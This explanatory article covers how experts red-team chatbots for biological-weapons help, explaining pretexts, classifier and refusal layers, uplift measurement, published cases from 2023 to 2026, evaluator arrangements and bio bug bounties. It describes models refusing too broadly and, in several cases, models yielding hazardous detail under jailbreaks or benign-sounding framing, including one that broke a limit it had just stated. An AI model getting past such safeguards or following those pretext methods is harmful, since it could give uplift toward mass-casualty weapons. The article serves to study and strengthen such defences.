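# How experts test chatbots for biological misuse by posing as novelists, ethicists and scientists

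## Red-teaming, safeguards and pretexts explained

Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tests chatbots by asking them about dangerous biology in an assumed role. Sometimes he poses as a crime writer looking for a plausible plot or an ethicist who wants to teach people. In many of the conversations he plays a version of himself, a researcher with questions about virology, according to *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons*, a 2026 New York Times report. Other biosecurity experts run similar tests, and AI companies hire some of them to examine a model before its release. The testers want to learn whether a chatbot gives out information that could help someone cause an outbreak, so that its maker can fix the problem.

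The cover story in such a test is a pretext, a false or unverifiable account of who is asking or why. A pretext can be true, as when Esvelt says he is a scientist, but a chatbot cannot tell his message from the same words typed by anyone else.

### Where red-teaming comes from

Red-teaming means testing a system by trying to make it fail, to find and fix its weaknesses. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the "red" to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussian forces and red pieces for the enemy. During the Cold War the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, ran simulations for the US government with the Soviet Union as the red side. In the 1980s the National Security Agency applied the idea to computers by having independent evaluators play the attacker against classified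 systems and report the weaknesses they found.

AI developers took the term "red team" from cybersecurity, where it means a group that tries to break into a network. An AI red team may do no hacking at all, according to *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?* from CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University. The team's members mostly type ordinary sentences and read the model's replies. At the hacker conference DEF CON in 2023, thousands of people signed up to test eight language models this way. One task was to get a model to confidently give a wrong answer to a maths problem, and another was to get it to reveal a fake credit card number.

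Red-teaming is loosely defined. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) describe it as adversarially probing AI systems to uncover harms, and note that it generally lacks structure. They reviewed 228 exercises and methods. Some lasted thirty minutes and others two weeks. Some used lay participants and others licensed professionals, and some never told participants what would count as a harmful answer. Readers therefore learn little from a company's announcement that it has red-teamed a model unless the company also explains who did the work and how.

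Informal probing is the least structured form of red-teaming. One person relies on their own judgement, with no fixed question set, comparison group or count of attempts. Esvelt's published conversations are closest to this. An advantage of the method is that an expert can follow up a surprising answer, which a fixed list of questions doesn't allow.

### The safeguards a request meets

A safeguard is anything meant to stop a model from giving dangerous help, including trained refusal, filters, account monitoring and access rules. Developers combine several because each one misses some cases.

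The request first goes to a classifier, a separate program that reads requests or answers and blocks dangerous ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for one of the models behind ChatGPT, describes a fast first-tier classifier that only checks whether a message touches on a sensitive field such as biology. A student's question about yeast might well trigger it, so a flag leads to closer inspection, not a block. Other systems act sooner. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that when the biology classifier on Claude Fable 5 fires, the request goes to Opus 5, a model with weaker biological abilities, and the user gets that model's answer.

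If the request reaches the main model, the model may decline it because its developer trained it to. This is called model-level refusal. A refusal can also be partial, with the model answering the harmless part of a question and leaving out the rest. OpenAI trains this behaviour separately from its classifiers so that the two are less likely to fail on the same inputs.

If the model begins to answer, a classifier checks the response, because a question that looks innocent can still draw out hazardous detail. In OpenAI's system, a second, slower program compares the response with a list of threat categories and blocks it if the risk is high. For some higher-risk uses, the company also monitors patterns in the model's internal computations as the model writes. If a pattern looks suspicious, the text on the user's screen pauses until a separate check clears or blocks the answer.

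This sequence of question, refusal and answer simplifies how current systems work. Anthropic's first design used separate classifiers for questions and answers. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a replacement that reads each answer together with its question, because an answer can look harmless alone but harmful beside the request that produced it. A check that uses little compute screens all traffic, and only the exchanges it flags go to a second check that uses more.

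The last layer works over days or weeks. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes staff investigating patterns of violations across an account, which can lead to anything from a warning to termination. When an account passes a risk threshold, OpenAI may give it a deeper automated review and sometimes a human review, and can then tighten its restrictions or ban it. OpenAI gives this layer a lot of weight because it thinks someone trying to build a weapon would probably need repeated, tailored troubleshooting across many steps. The company therefore worries less about one bad answer slipping past one layer than about persistent probing. An expert who holds only one conversation barely tests this layer.

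Companies also loosen safeguards for some customers whose identity and purpose they have checked, an arrangement called trusted access. OpenAI runs such a programme for life-science organisations, but it still monitors their use and blocks the most dangerous kinds of help.

When a chatbot refuses a request, an outside tester usually cannot tell whether the refusal came from the model or from a classifier. OpenAI tells the private red-teaming firms it works with which stage blocked a request, but it does not tell ordinary users.

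### Three kinds of pretext

A persona is a claim about who is asking and, usually, why. One persona in Esvelt's tests, for example, is an ethicist asking for educational reasons. Testers use personas to find out whether a respectable identity changes a chatbot's answer to a request for the same information. If it does, the safeguard depends on a claim that anyone can make.

In fictional framing, a tester posing as a crime writer says the answer will be used only in a story. This is worth testing because a novelist seldom needs a method that works. A novel about an art forger, for example, needs the messy studio and the dread of the expert's visit, but not a pigment recipe that would fool a laboratory. The tester therefore checks whether the model only writes a convincing scene or also supplies a working method.

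A user who claims expertise is saying that they are competent and need the information for work, for example as a virologist. Many people who say this are telling the truth, and developers who ignore the claim lose useful customers. But Anthropic warns that sophisticated actors know how to make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. Testers want to know whether a model gives more detail to a self-described specialist, and whether there is a point at which the extra detail stops.

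These kinds of pretext overlap in practice. The crime writer is both a persona and a fictional framing, and Esvelt's version of himself combines a persona with a claim of expertise. The model can't verify any of them, so a user's stated identity is weak evidence of who they are.

Pretexts differ from jailbreaks, which OpenAI defines as adversarial prompts designed to get around a model's refusal training and draw out harmful help. A question asked under a pretext is one that a real novelist or virologist might send word for word in good faith. The New York Times also distinguishes the two, reporting the experts' conversations first and then, separately, its own attempt at a standard jailbreak. The two can overlap, since a fictional framing engineered specifically to break refusals would count as a jailbreak under OpenAI's definition.

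Jailbreaks and plain questions asked under a pretext reveal different faults. A successful jailbreak shows that a determined person can get past the safeguards, so the developer needs to make them harder to break. When a plain question under a pretext brings out hazardous detail, the safeguards may be working as designed, and the developer has to reconsider what they should allow.

### Dual-use knowledge, over-refusal and uplift

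Drawing that line is hard because so much of biology is dual-use, meaning it can serve both legitimate research and harm. Anthropic gives two examples from medicine. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and they developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Someone asking a chatbot about either project would have a good reason to ask about a dangerous substance.

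A developer that blocks everything near such topics will decline many harmless or legitimate requests, which is called over-refusal. By Anthropic's own account, Fable 5 went on sale with almost all biology questions blocked, and the company expected this to frustrate people who only wanted to understand a lab result or study for a class. As a deliberate safety margin, the classifier also blocked questions that were very likely benign. Anthropic narrowed this margin in August 2026, and in its tests about 85% fewer biology requests were diverted to the weaker model. Questions in virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked.

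Making a model more cautious tends to make it less useful. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards on and compared it with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reports that refusals of the requests SecureBio thought a model should refuse rose from 66.2% to 82.9%, while the share of benign requests that got through fell from 99% to 95.3%. Whether that is a good exchange depends on how much harm the extra refusals prevent, which refusal rates don't measure.

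To settle it one has to measure uplift: how much better someone does a task with a model than with the other resources they have. The comparison is with a person who has a search engine and a library, not with a person who has nothing. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose a simple ratio,

U = (performance of a person with AI) / (performance of a person without AI).

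If novices repairing bicycles with a manual and a web browser fix four faults out of ten, and similar novices who also have a chatbot fix six, then U is 6/4, or 1.5. A value of 1 means the chatbot added nothing. If the first group fixes none and the second fixes some, U is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning that the AI has given people an ability they did not have before. They also want a third condition in which the AI does the task alone, to show whether the people contributed anything or merely passed on its output.

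### Knowing, telling and helping

A tester reading a chatbot's answer needs to find out whether the model has the hazardous information, whether it will disclose it to a user, and whether the answer would help that user do anything. People arguing about chatbots and biological weapons often mistake evidence on one of these questions for evidence on another.

Refusals can make a model appear to know less than it does. GPT-6 Astra scored 63.33% on a set of 60 multiple-choice questions about hard-to-find practical laboratory know-how, below the 80% that OpenAI uses as its expert baseline. But the model had declined to answer many of the questions. When OpenAI counted every refusal or partial answer as correct, the score rose to 90%. The model would surely have got some of those questions wrong, so its true level of knowledge lies somewhere between the two scores. SecureBio instead corrects for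 refusals by leaving refused questions out of the calculation. Developers can also test a "helpful-only" version of a model, one without the usual refusals, to measure its knowledge more directly.

A fluent answer can mislead in the opposite direction, because chatbots can sound confident when they are wrong. An alarming reply shows that the model will answer the question, but not that the answer is correct. Only someone who knows the field can judge that, which is one reason companies hire virologists for this work instead of relying on general testers.

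Whether a chatbot answers a dangerous question depends on its safeguards as much as on the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model. Fable, the version for general use, has additional safeguards that prevent it from doing certain tasks in high-risk fields such as biology. A tester who asked both the same question could get a refusal from Fable and an answer from Mythos, even though the two have the same knowledge.

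Whether an answer helps is the hardest of the three to establish from a conversation. Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, told The New York Times that plausible-sounding text is enormously different from what a person would need in order to act. Laboratory work gives some support to this view. OpenAI hypothesizes that hands-on skill and troubleshooting are among the main obstacles for a novice, and a page of accurate instructions does not supply them. Unlike a written page, however, a chatbot can respond when an attempt goes wrong. An experiment could measure how much that helps a beginner, but most red-teaming does not measure this. Vaccaro and colleagues observe that the exercises typically end as soon as harmful content appears, with no comparison group working from ordinary web searches.

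Developers have had to make decisions without waiting for an answer. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) recount in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards after their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to develop biological weapons. The companies had not shown that their models would help such people, but they judged the possibility reason enough to add the safeguards.

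## What experts asked chatbots and what came back, 2023 to 2026

Few tests of this kind have been publicly documented, and Kevin Esvelt was involved in most of them. He devised a classroom exercise at MIT in 2023, supplied the materials for a demonstration to White House officials the same year, and gave reporters several of the conversations that The New York Times described in April 2026. The cases therefore corroborate one another less than independent tests would. Ordinary users' questions are even harder to establish, because most of the information about them comes from journalists' sources inside the AI companies.

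### The classroom exercise at MIT

*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, June 2023) describes one hour of an MIT course called Safeguarding the Future. The class tested whether chatbots would help people without scientific training to cause a pandemic. Non-scientist students and instructors formed three groups of three or four, and anyone with graduate training in the sciences sat out. Each group shared one computer and could ask up to 25 questions of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The groups could also use GPT-3.5, Microsoft's Bing, Google's Bard and several open-source models.

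The answers covered planning and acquisition. Together, the three groups got four candidate pathogens, references to published laboratory methods and advice on obtaining materials. The chatbots gave most of this freely, occasionally warning against misuse. Two groups met refusals and got past them with jailbreaks they had found online, while the third met none. Soice and colleagues don't mention assigning participants a role, but some participants gave a benign reason for asking. Because the exercise mixed plain questions, pretexts and jailbreaks, its results can't be attributed to any one of them.

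In their main conclusion, Soice and colleagues expected chatbots to put pandemic-class agents within wide reach as soon as scientists credibly identified such agents, even for people with little or no laboratory training. In their detailed analysis, however, they concede that chatbots could not yet guide a non-expert through reliably causing a pandemic, and certainly not in an hour. One of the four candidates would certainly cause a pandemic if released, but they judged it out of reach for non-scientists, and the chatbots had missed a requirement for producing it. The other three were much less certain to cause one. Soice and colleagues attributed the chatbots' failure mainly to how little the public knows about which agents could cause a pandemic, rather than to weak models or good safeguards.

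The paper names the candidates and cites the scientific literature on them, so a virologist can judge whether the answers, as the students reported them, match published science. But nobody outside the room can check what the chatbots wrote. Soice and colleagues call the work a qualitative classroom exercise and say it lacked repeated prompts and detailed records. At the end of the hour, each group reported what it had found, and Esvelt drafted the paper from those reports with help from GPT-4.

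The participants could also use search engines on their own devices, so some of what they learned may have come from ordinary searching. No group used a search engine alone. The participants had also heard experts discuss biological risk earlier in the course, so they knew better than most people what to ask.

Two US senators cited the hour-long classroom exercise when they asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, to look into AI and biological weapons, according to the news service Science|Business. Neither OpenAI nor Google answered the news service's requests for comment, so there is no company account of the session to compare with the paper's.

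Some details changed in a later Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article critical of the alarm. *Apathy and hyperbole cloud the real risks of AI bioweapons* calls the exercise a thought experiment with undergraduates, but Soice and colleagues mention only non-scientist students and instructors, who questioned real chatbots.

### The box at the White House

In spring 2023 Rocco Casagrande carried a small black box into a building beside the West Wing of the White House to brief officials on AI and biological weapons. Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector, was then chair of Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy. The box held about a dozen test tubes of unassembled biological materials. They were not infectious, and turning them into anything dangerous would have taken skilled laboratory work.

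Journalists have told the story in two ways. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024) focuses on Casagrande and says a chatbot gave him the recipe. In the New York Times version from 2026, Esvelt asked the chatbot for help, put the materials into tubes and packed the box, and an unnamed colleague took it to the meeting.

The two versions mostly fit together. *Biological weapons from AI?* (Chemjobber, 2024), a blog post by a sceptical chemist, quotes a longer passage of the Bloomberg article in which Casagrande turns to Esvelt to buy the synthetic DNA. So Esvelt obtained the material, and Casagrande took it to the White House and gave the briefing. The unnamed colleague is almost certainly Casagrande. It is less clear who packed the tubes, because in Bloomberg's account Casagrande did that too.

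The journalists also disagree about which chatbot was used. Bloomberg names Anthropic's Claude, and The New York Times names OpenAI's ChatGPT. Claude is the likelier source for Casagrande's part, since he had been red-teaming for Anthropic, which left him free to brief the government on his findings. Esvelt may have put a similar request to ChatGPT while preparing the materials, in which case each report is right about the man it follows. Neither report includes a transcript that would show which chatbot was used.

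In December 2023, Casagrande submitted a statement to a Senate forum on AI. *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande* (Casagrande, 2023) describes his testing that year but does not mention the box. His staff, who had advanced degrees in virology or microbiology, wrote several dozen questions covering every stage of developing a biological weapon. He does not mention using a pretext. The team asked each question at least ten times because a model can answer the same question differently each time.

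The models often made mistakes or invented things, but they answered almost every question accurately at least some of the time, and a few critical ones nearly always. One team member, a former postdoctoral researcher in a laboratory that studied a pandemic-capable virus, found that the models could troubleshoot common problems about as well as a postdoc. Casagrande's team then asked more than a dozen questions 10,000 times, using versions that simulated the models of several months or a year earlier. These versions did significantly worse, which Casagrande took as a sign that the errors would soon fade.

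Repeating the questions let Casagrande estimate how often a model gets the answer right, which the classroom exercise did not show. But his statement describes only what he felt able to share publicly and gives neither the questions nor the scores, so readers have to rely on his summary and reputation. He told the senators that the red-teaming could not by itself establish whether the knowledge would enable an attacker, or whether a search engine or a library would have served as well.

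The only evidence the box added to this testing was that somebody could buy the materials. But the buyer was a well-known MIT geneticist working with a former weapons inspector, and a supplier might have treated a stranger differently. The officials saw ingredients and could not judge how far these were from a working pathogen. Chemjobber thought that Casagrande might as well have brought a raw steak, and that only non-scientists would find the box impressive.

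### The New York Times conversations

By April 2026 chatbots were far more capable, and their makers had added many of the safeguards that the 2023 models lacked. That month The New York Times reported on more than a dozen conversations, shared by scientists, in which publicly available models gave out dangerous information. The newspaper also described one test on a model that its maker had not yet released.

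An AI company hired David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University, to test a chatbot. One evening in the summer of 2025, it gave him answers about laboratory work and about planning an attack. He was most disturbed that it suggested ideas he had not thought to ask for, and he went for a walk to clear his head. Relman asked the newspaper reporting on the test to withhold the pathogen and other specifics, and a confidentiality agreement prevented him from naming the chatbot. He said the company added some safeguards after his test, but he considered them insufficient.

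Nearly all of this comes from Relman's own account. The article does not mention a transcript of his session or any role he assumed in it. The company is unnamed, so nobody can ask it for its account, and outsiders could not repeat the test because the model was not yet public. Relman has advised the US government on biological threats, so there is good reason to trust his judgement of the biology. But readers cannot know how long he had to press the chatbot, or how many of his other questions it had refused.

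Esvelt's conversations are easier to place because he named the products. They included:

- a planning conversation with ChatGPT
- two conversations with Google's Gemini, one about agriculture and one about planning
- a conversation with Claude about designing a toxic substance for use on animals, which Esvelt believed a biologist could adapt to people

He held back others because he thought them too dangerous to share, so even the reporters saw only a selection.

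In the ChatGPT conversation, the model repeatedly warned Esvelt and declined to do one analysis because it would be too easy to repurpose for harm. Later in the same conversation, it produced a closely related analysis. OpenAI replied that the example would not meaningfully increase anyone's ability to cause harm. Even if OpenAI is right, the model failed to keep to a limit it had just stated. Readers don't need to know any biology to see this in the passages the newspaper printed.

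Esvelt's pretexts are harder to connect with the answers because The New York Times doesn't say which conversations he held as a crime writer, an ethicist or a scientist. Readers can't tell whether a given answer went to the supposed novelist or the scientist, or whether either got more than a person who offered no reason for asking. Finding out would require putting the same question to the same model many times in each role, and Esvelt's published conversations include no such comparison.

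A scientist in the American Midwest, who requested anonymity for fear of professional reprisal, received the longest answer in the report. He asked Google's Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and compiles long reports, for a laboratory protocol for a virus that had once caused a pandemic. It returned 8,000 words on acquiring and assembling the genetic material. He found the answer partly wrong but thought it could still significantly help someone with malicious intent. The article mentions no cover story, so he may have asked directly.

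Those 8,000 words are hard to assess because a long answer can be mostly background, and the newspaper does not specify which parts were wrong. A minor error might hardly matter, but an error in a crucial step could make the whole protocol useless to a beginner, even if an experienced virologist could correct it. Google said that its newest models would no longer answer the request, but the newspaper noted that a recent report had found Google's latest model worse than other leading chatbots at refusing high-risk biological questions.

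The reporters also ran their own tests. Esvelt had told them that Anthropic adjusted Claude's filters so that it would refuse to discuss a particular threat to crops. When they asked Claude about it, it refused but offered to continue the conversation with an older version, which answered in detail. Anthropic said it had deliberately arranged for Claude to offer the older version, because older models are less likely to provide harmful information. The reporters also tried a standard jailbreak on ChatGPT, which then discussed details of the virus behind the White House demonstration.

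These two checks are valuable because in each, someone other than the original tester questioned the chatbot. The newspaper also showed the transcripts to seven experts in virology and biosecurity, whose reactions varied. The companies disputed how dangerous the conversations were but did not claim that anyone had made them up. Readers can therefore be fairly confident that the chatbots gave the kinds of answers described.

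It is much less clear how typical those answers were. The scientists chose which conversations to share, and the article gives no count of refused attempts. Some of those involved also had interests in the matter. Esvelt has consulted for Anthropic and OpenAI, and he wants the industry to censor a wider range of biological information. The New York Times is suing OpenAI over copyright, as the article discloses.

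### Hundreds of users' questions to ChatGPT

The same article also describes a criminal case. In August 2025, police in the Indian state of Gujarat arrested a 35-year-old physician and accused him of trying to extract a toxin for an attack on behalf of the Islamic State group. A lead investigator told The New York Times that the doctor had sought advice from ChatGPT and Google's AI-powered search. OpenAI responded that, based on public reports, he had looked for information that was already online.

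A Wall Street Journal investigation covered a much larger group of users and was published on 25 July 2026, according to CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026). According to Pearl's Gizmodo article *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (2026), the Journal found that hundreds of people around the world asked ChatGPT how to make poisons and biological weapons in the summer of 2025, and that some of them got instructions. The Journal's sources were current and former employees of the big AI companies, along with policy advisers and researchers who study biological weapons.

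OpenAI told the Journal that most of the questions concerned poisons. A poison may threaten one person or a few, whereas the biosecurity experts worry chiefly about something that spreads. The Journal's count combines poisons and biological weapons, and neither Pearl nor the other outlets that summarised the investigation give a separate figure for biological weapons.

The answers troubled staff at the company. Some users received step-by-step guides that employees thought a high-school biology student could follow, according to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*. Experts in biology and terrorism later reviewed the exchanges and judged some of them "deadly accurate", a phrase Pearl quotes from the Journal. The Journal learned of this verdict secondhand, from unnamed people familiar with the matter, and did not publish the exchanges. It is unclear how many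 the experts judged this way.

Pearl reads the Journal as describing real use of ChatGPT, not tests, but notes that it never fully explains how the questions came to light. The summaries also omit the users' stated reasons for asking. Some users may have meant harm, and others may have been curious teenagers or novelists doing research. An outside tester with an ordinary account and a cover story would have looked much the same to OpenAI's staff. The total also leaves out anyone whose questions went unnoticed.

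OpenAI banned the users but did not report them to the authorities, and the law did not require it to. The company told the Journal that it contacts law enforcement when it sees a credible real-world danger. If it followed that policy, it judged that none of these users posed such a danger. Nobody outside the company can review that judgement, and a ban does not stop someone from opening another account or using a different chatbot.

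The Journal's sources also described a disagreement within OpenAI. The Decoder reports that in the summer of 2025 the company internally flagged its new model, GPT-5, as high-risk because it could help people with limited education create biological hazards. Employees kept finding worrying answers after the release, but OpenAI lowered the rating that autumn. Executives reportedly did not want to block health researchers, so they told staff that the models should not refuse too often. The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* mentions only that OpenAI rated GPT-5 and the later GPT-5.6 models "High" for biological and chemical risk and added safeguards. Both accounts could be true if the rating changed over time, but neither outlet explains the discrepancy.

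Cisco, a maker of networking equipment, tested 15 models from five companies with attacks spread over several messages. The attacks succeeded between 7.9% and 88.3% of the time, depending on the model. SiliconANGLE's *Cisco report finds no closed frontier AI model is safe* (2026) gives this range for attacks in general, while The Next Web applies it to biological weapons.

In September 2026, Anthropic published five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have contributed to biological weapons (Gounder, 2026, *Anthropic report*). The company had banned several accounts over the previous eight months, Common Dreams reported. Anthropic put its name to these cases, while the Journal had to rely on unnamed sources for its account of ChatGPT's users. But Anthropic also detected the cases itself, chose which to publish and decided how much to reveal.

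## Who does the testing and how it is organised

David Relman worked under a confidentiality agreement with the company that hired him, while Kevin Esvelt worked as an ordinary user and was free to share what he saw. Independent evaluators, government institutes and people competing for cash rewards also test what biological information chatbots will provide. The terms testers work under determine how much they can see and whether anyone outside the company learns the result.

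AI companies began to publicise this kind of testing in 2023. That March, OpenAI wrote in its GPT-4 technical report that more than 50 outside experts, including specialists in biological risk, had tried to make the model misbehave. OpenAI used their findings to train the model to refuse dangerous requests more often. In July, Anthropic announced that biosecurity experts had spent over 150 hours red-teaming its models. Rocco Casagrande was among Anthropic's testers that year.

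Five arrangements are now common:

| Who tests | Access | Pay | Confidentiality | Who grades the answers | Who can demand a fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts hired by a company | Model before release | Fee from the company | Agreement with the company | The expert, then the company | Nobody outside the company |
| Independent evaluators | Several versions before release, some without safeguards | Grants and contracts; sometimes costs from the company | Evaluator publishes, but withholds hazards and trade secrets | The evaluator | Nobody, but the evaluator can publish |
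| Government institutes | Models and safeguards, before and after release | Public money | Depends on the agreement | The institute | Nobody, where testing is voluntary |
| Bounty hunters | Current model with its safeguards on | $50,000 at OpenAI, up to $35,000 at Anthropic, for success only | Non-disclosure agreement | The company | Nobody outside the company |
| Academics and journalists | Public products | Nothing from the company | Their own judgement | Themselves, or experts they consult | Nobody, but they can publish |

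### Experts hired before release

Companies hire outside experts when their own staff lack the knowledge or the time. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the large AI developers, calls this "supplementation" and distinguishes it from work that checks a company's safety claims. For example, a hired virologist might design questions for one specialised field and leave the overall judgement of risk to the company. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* describes using experts in this way to test how well its safeguards work in realistic scenarios.

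This arrangement's weakness is that the company alone decides what to do about the expert's report. Relman found the company's response to his test insufficient but could not make it do more.

Outsiders could judge such tests better if companies described them more fully. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025) says a report on a red-teaming exercise should give the participants' expertise in biology, their experience with the AI system and the models they tested. The public account of Relman's test gives his expertise but not the model.

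### Independent evaluators

In Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI testing organisation Humane Intelligence, objects to a system in which "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". An independent evaluator chooses its own methods and grades the answers itself, but it still needs the company's cooperation to get a model before its release.

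SecureBio, the nonprofit that tested GPT-6 Astra, has published the rules it follows. It asks for versions of a model without safety filters or safety training. It writes its own public report and discloses there if it thinks its access was inadequate. The developer sees the report in advance and can ask SecureBio to remove confidential business information, but it cannot remove results because they are unfavourable.

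SecureBio asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment and accepts no money from others. It discloses which arrangement applies and refuses any payment that depends on the results. Much of its support comes from other sources. It reports a multi-year grant from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, and has won contracts from the US government and the European Commission.

Few evaluators can count on that much support. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* argues that philanthropy is too unpredictable to sustain the field, and proposes that the leading AI companies pay into a common fund. This would make evaluators less dependent on the company whose model they were testing, but it would not guarantee them access to the model. The Frontier Model Forum describes developers deciding when to bring in outside assessors and how deeply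 to involve them, so a company could choose not to invite a critical evaluator back.

### SecureBio's assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows what an evaluator can do with good access. OpenAI gave SecureBio the model on 26 October 2026. SecureBio delivered preliminary findings on 30 October, received updated versions on 6 November and submitted its final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model to the public on 17 November, and SecureBio published its summary on 2 December.

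The assessment had four parts:

- **Knowledge tests.** The model answered difficult questions about biology research and laboratory work, and SecureBio compared its scores with those of experts with PhDs.
- **Agentic tests.** The model used software tools to carry out jobs with many steps. In one of them it had to rebuild published biological AI tools from the scientific papers describing them.
- **A refusal test.** SecureBio used BioTIER, a collection of hazardous and harmless biology questions, to see which ones the model would decline.
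- **Manual questioning.** SecureBio's virologists talked to the model to explore what it knew and whether it would answer high-risk questions.

GPT-6.2 Astra scored high on the knowledge tests, but not much higher than GPT-6 Astra. Its first version scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which focuses on practical laboratory problems. GPT-6 Astra scored roughly three percentage points lower, and the expert baseline is 21.6%. On two of the other knowledge tests, GPT-6.2 Astra did worse than the earlier model. A version without safeguards also rebuilt the biological AI tools, and its copies achieved between 77.9% and 106.6% of the originals' published performance.

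The manual questioning is the part closest to what Esvelt does. SecureBio explained in more detail how it organises this questioning after an earlier assessment, of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It assigned three scientists with a combined 36 years of laboratory experience in virology and microbiology. They spent about 22 hours in open-ended conversation with two versions of the model, during a week when OpenAI had turned off its biological content filters. They did not concentrate on jailbreaks, but they found that presenting a request as benign sometimes weakened a refusal.

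SecureBio tested several versions of GPT-6.2 Astra with different safeguards. Some had all the safeguards that ordinary users would encounter. One had OpenAI's biology classifiers turned off but kept the refusals learned in training, which showed how well those refusals worked on their own. Another was "railfree", the term that SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* uses for a helpful-only model with its outer filters also turned off. SecureBio used this version to measure what the model could do for someone who had defeated every safeguard.

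The most important finding came from that second comparison, on an agentic test SecureBio uses to measure help with a hazardous task. With classifiers off, the early version refused only 2.1% of requests, while earlier OpenAI models had refused all of them under the same conditions. In some runs GPT-6.2 Astra made the request safer before helping, but SecureBio warned that the help could still serve a harmful purpose.

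SecureBio reported the problem in its preliminary findings, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused 100% of the requests with its classifiers still off. In the versions with full safeguards, the classifiers had blocked every request throughout, so SecureBio would have missed the fault if it had tested only those versions.

Ordinary users would therefore have received this help from the early version only if they got past the classifiers. The finding matters because some people may do that with a jailbreak, and because OpenAI can turn classifiers off for customers with trusted access. In either case, the model's refusal may be the only remaining safeguard against a dangerous answer.

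The perfect score after the update is good evidence that OpenAI fixed the fault on this test, but weaker evidence about other hazardous requests, because a developer can train a model to refuse one kind of task without making it more cautious in general. SecureBio reduces this risk by keeping some tasks entirely to itself, giving developers overall scores instead of results for each task, and forbidding them to train on its tests. SecureBio had no power to make OpenAI change anything, but it found the fault early enough for the company to choose to fix it before release.

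SecureBio and Sequitur Research, both outside groups, tested the model. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes Sequitur's evaluation of how much laboratory work GPT-6.2 Astra could do on its own in a simulation with harmless organisms. The result is hard to compare with SecureBio's because, as the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges, evaluators have no common technical standards.

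NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, and Concordia AI run a working group of biology evaluators that is trying to improve this testing (NTI, 2026). SecureBio gives the group technical advice. The group distinguishes between tests of a model, of a complete system, of its safeguards and of how AI changes what people can do. SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra covers the first three. NTI says that none of these tests directly measures biological risk.

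### Government institutes

Government testers have knowledge that companies and nonprofits usually lack. Anthropic observes in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) that governments know more about the plans and intentions of people who might attempt an attack. A virologist can judge whether a chatbot's answer is correct, but an intelligence agency may know better whether anyone is looking for it.

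Anthropic describes its tests with the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation as voluntary. OpenAI also works with both. According to OpenAI, the UK institute began red-teaming its biological safeguards in May 2025, including those for GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, a version that can browse websites and carry out tasks for a user. The two organisations agreed to continue the work beyond a single launch. Ongoing testing is useful because companies also adjust safeguards between launches, as Anthropic did when it narrowed Fable 5's biology filter in August 2026.

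A voluntary arrangement gives an institute influence but no right to delay a release. The European Commission has more power because it enforces the EU's AI Act. SecureBio belongs to a group of organisations that will spend three years helping the Commission monitor whether AI makes biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear threats more accessible. Its work includes supplying existing biology tests and writing new ones. Poor results could support action by a regulator, whereas companies decide for themselves how to respond to SecureBio's private assessments.

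The institutes also try to agree on methods. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026) has published guidance for outside evaluators. Its members are the European Union and nine countries, including the UK, the US, Japan and Kenya. China, which makes many of the best openly available models, is not a member, though evaluators working in China take part in NTI's group.

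### Bug bounties for biology

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who find a fault. Software companies have long used bug bounties to find security holes, and OpenAI and Anthropic now run separate ones for biology. Both companies are looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats the safeguards across a whole set of dangerous questions.

OpenAI opened a biology bounty for ChatGPT Agent in July 2025. It offered $25,000 to the first person to get answers to all ten questions with a single jailbreak, and $10,000 to the first team to do so with several jailbreaks. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) describes a similar challenge that followed in September. By April 2026 the number of questions had fallen to five, but OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) also required the jailbreak to avoid triggering the company's moderation.

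In July 2026 OpenAI turned these occasional contests into a permanent private programme and doubled the main reward to $50,000. It may pay less for a partial success. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and accepted applicants sign a non-disclosure agreement. The programme has covered GPT-5.6 since 27 July, and OpenAI says it will tell participants about later changes.

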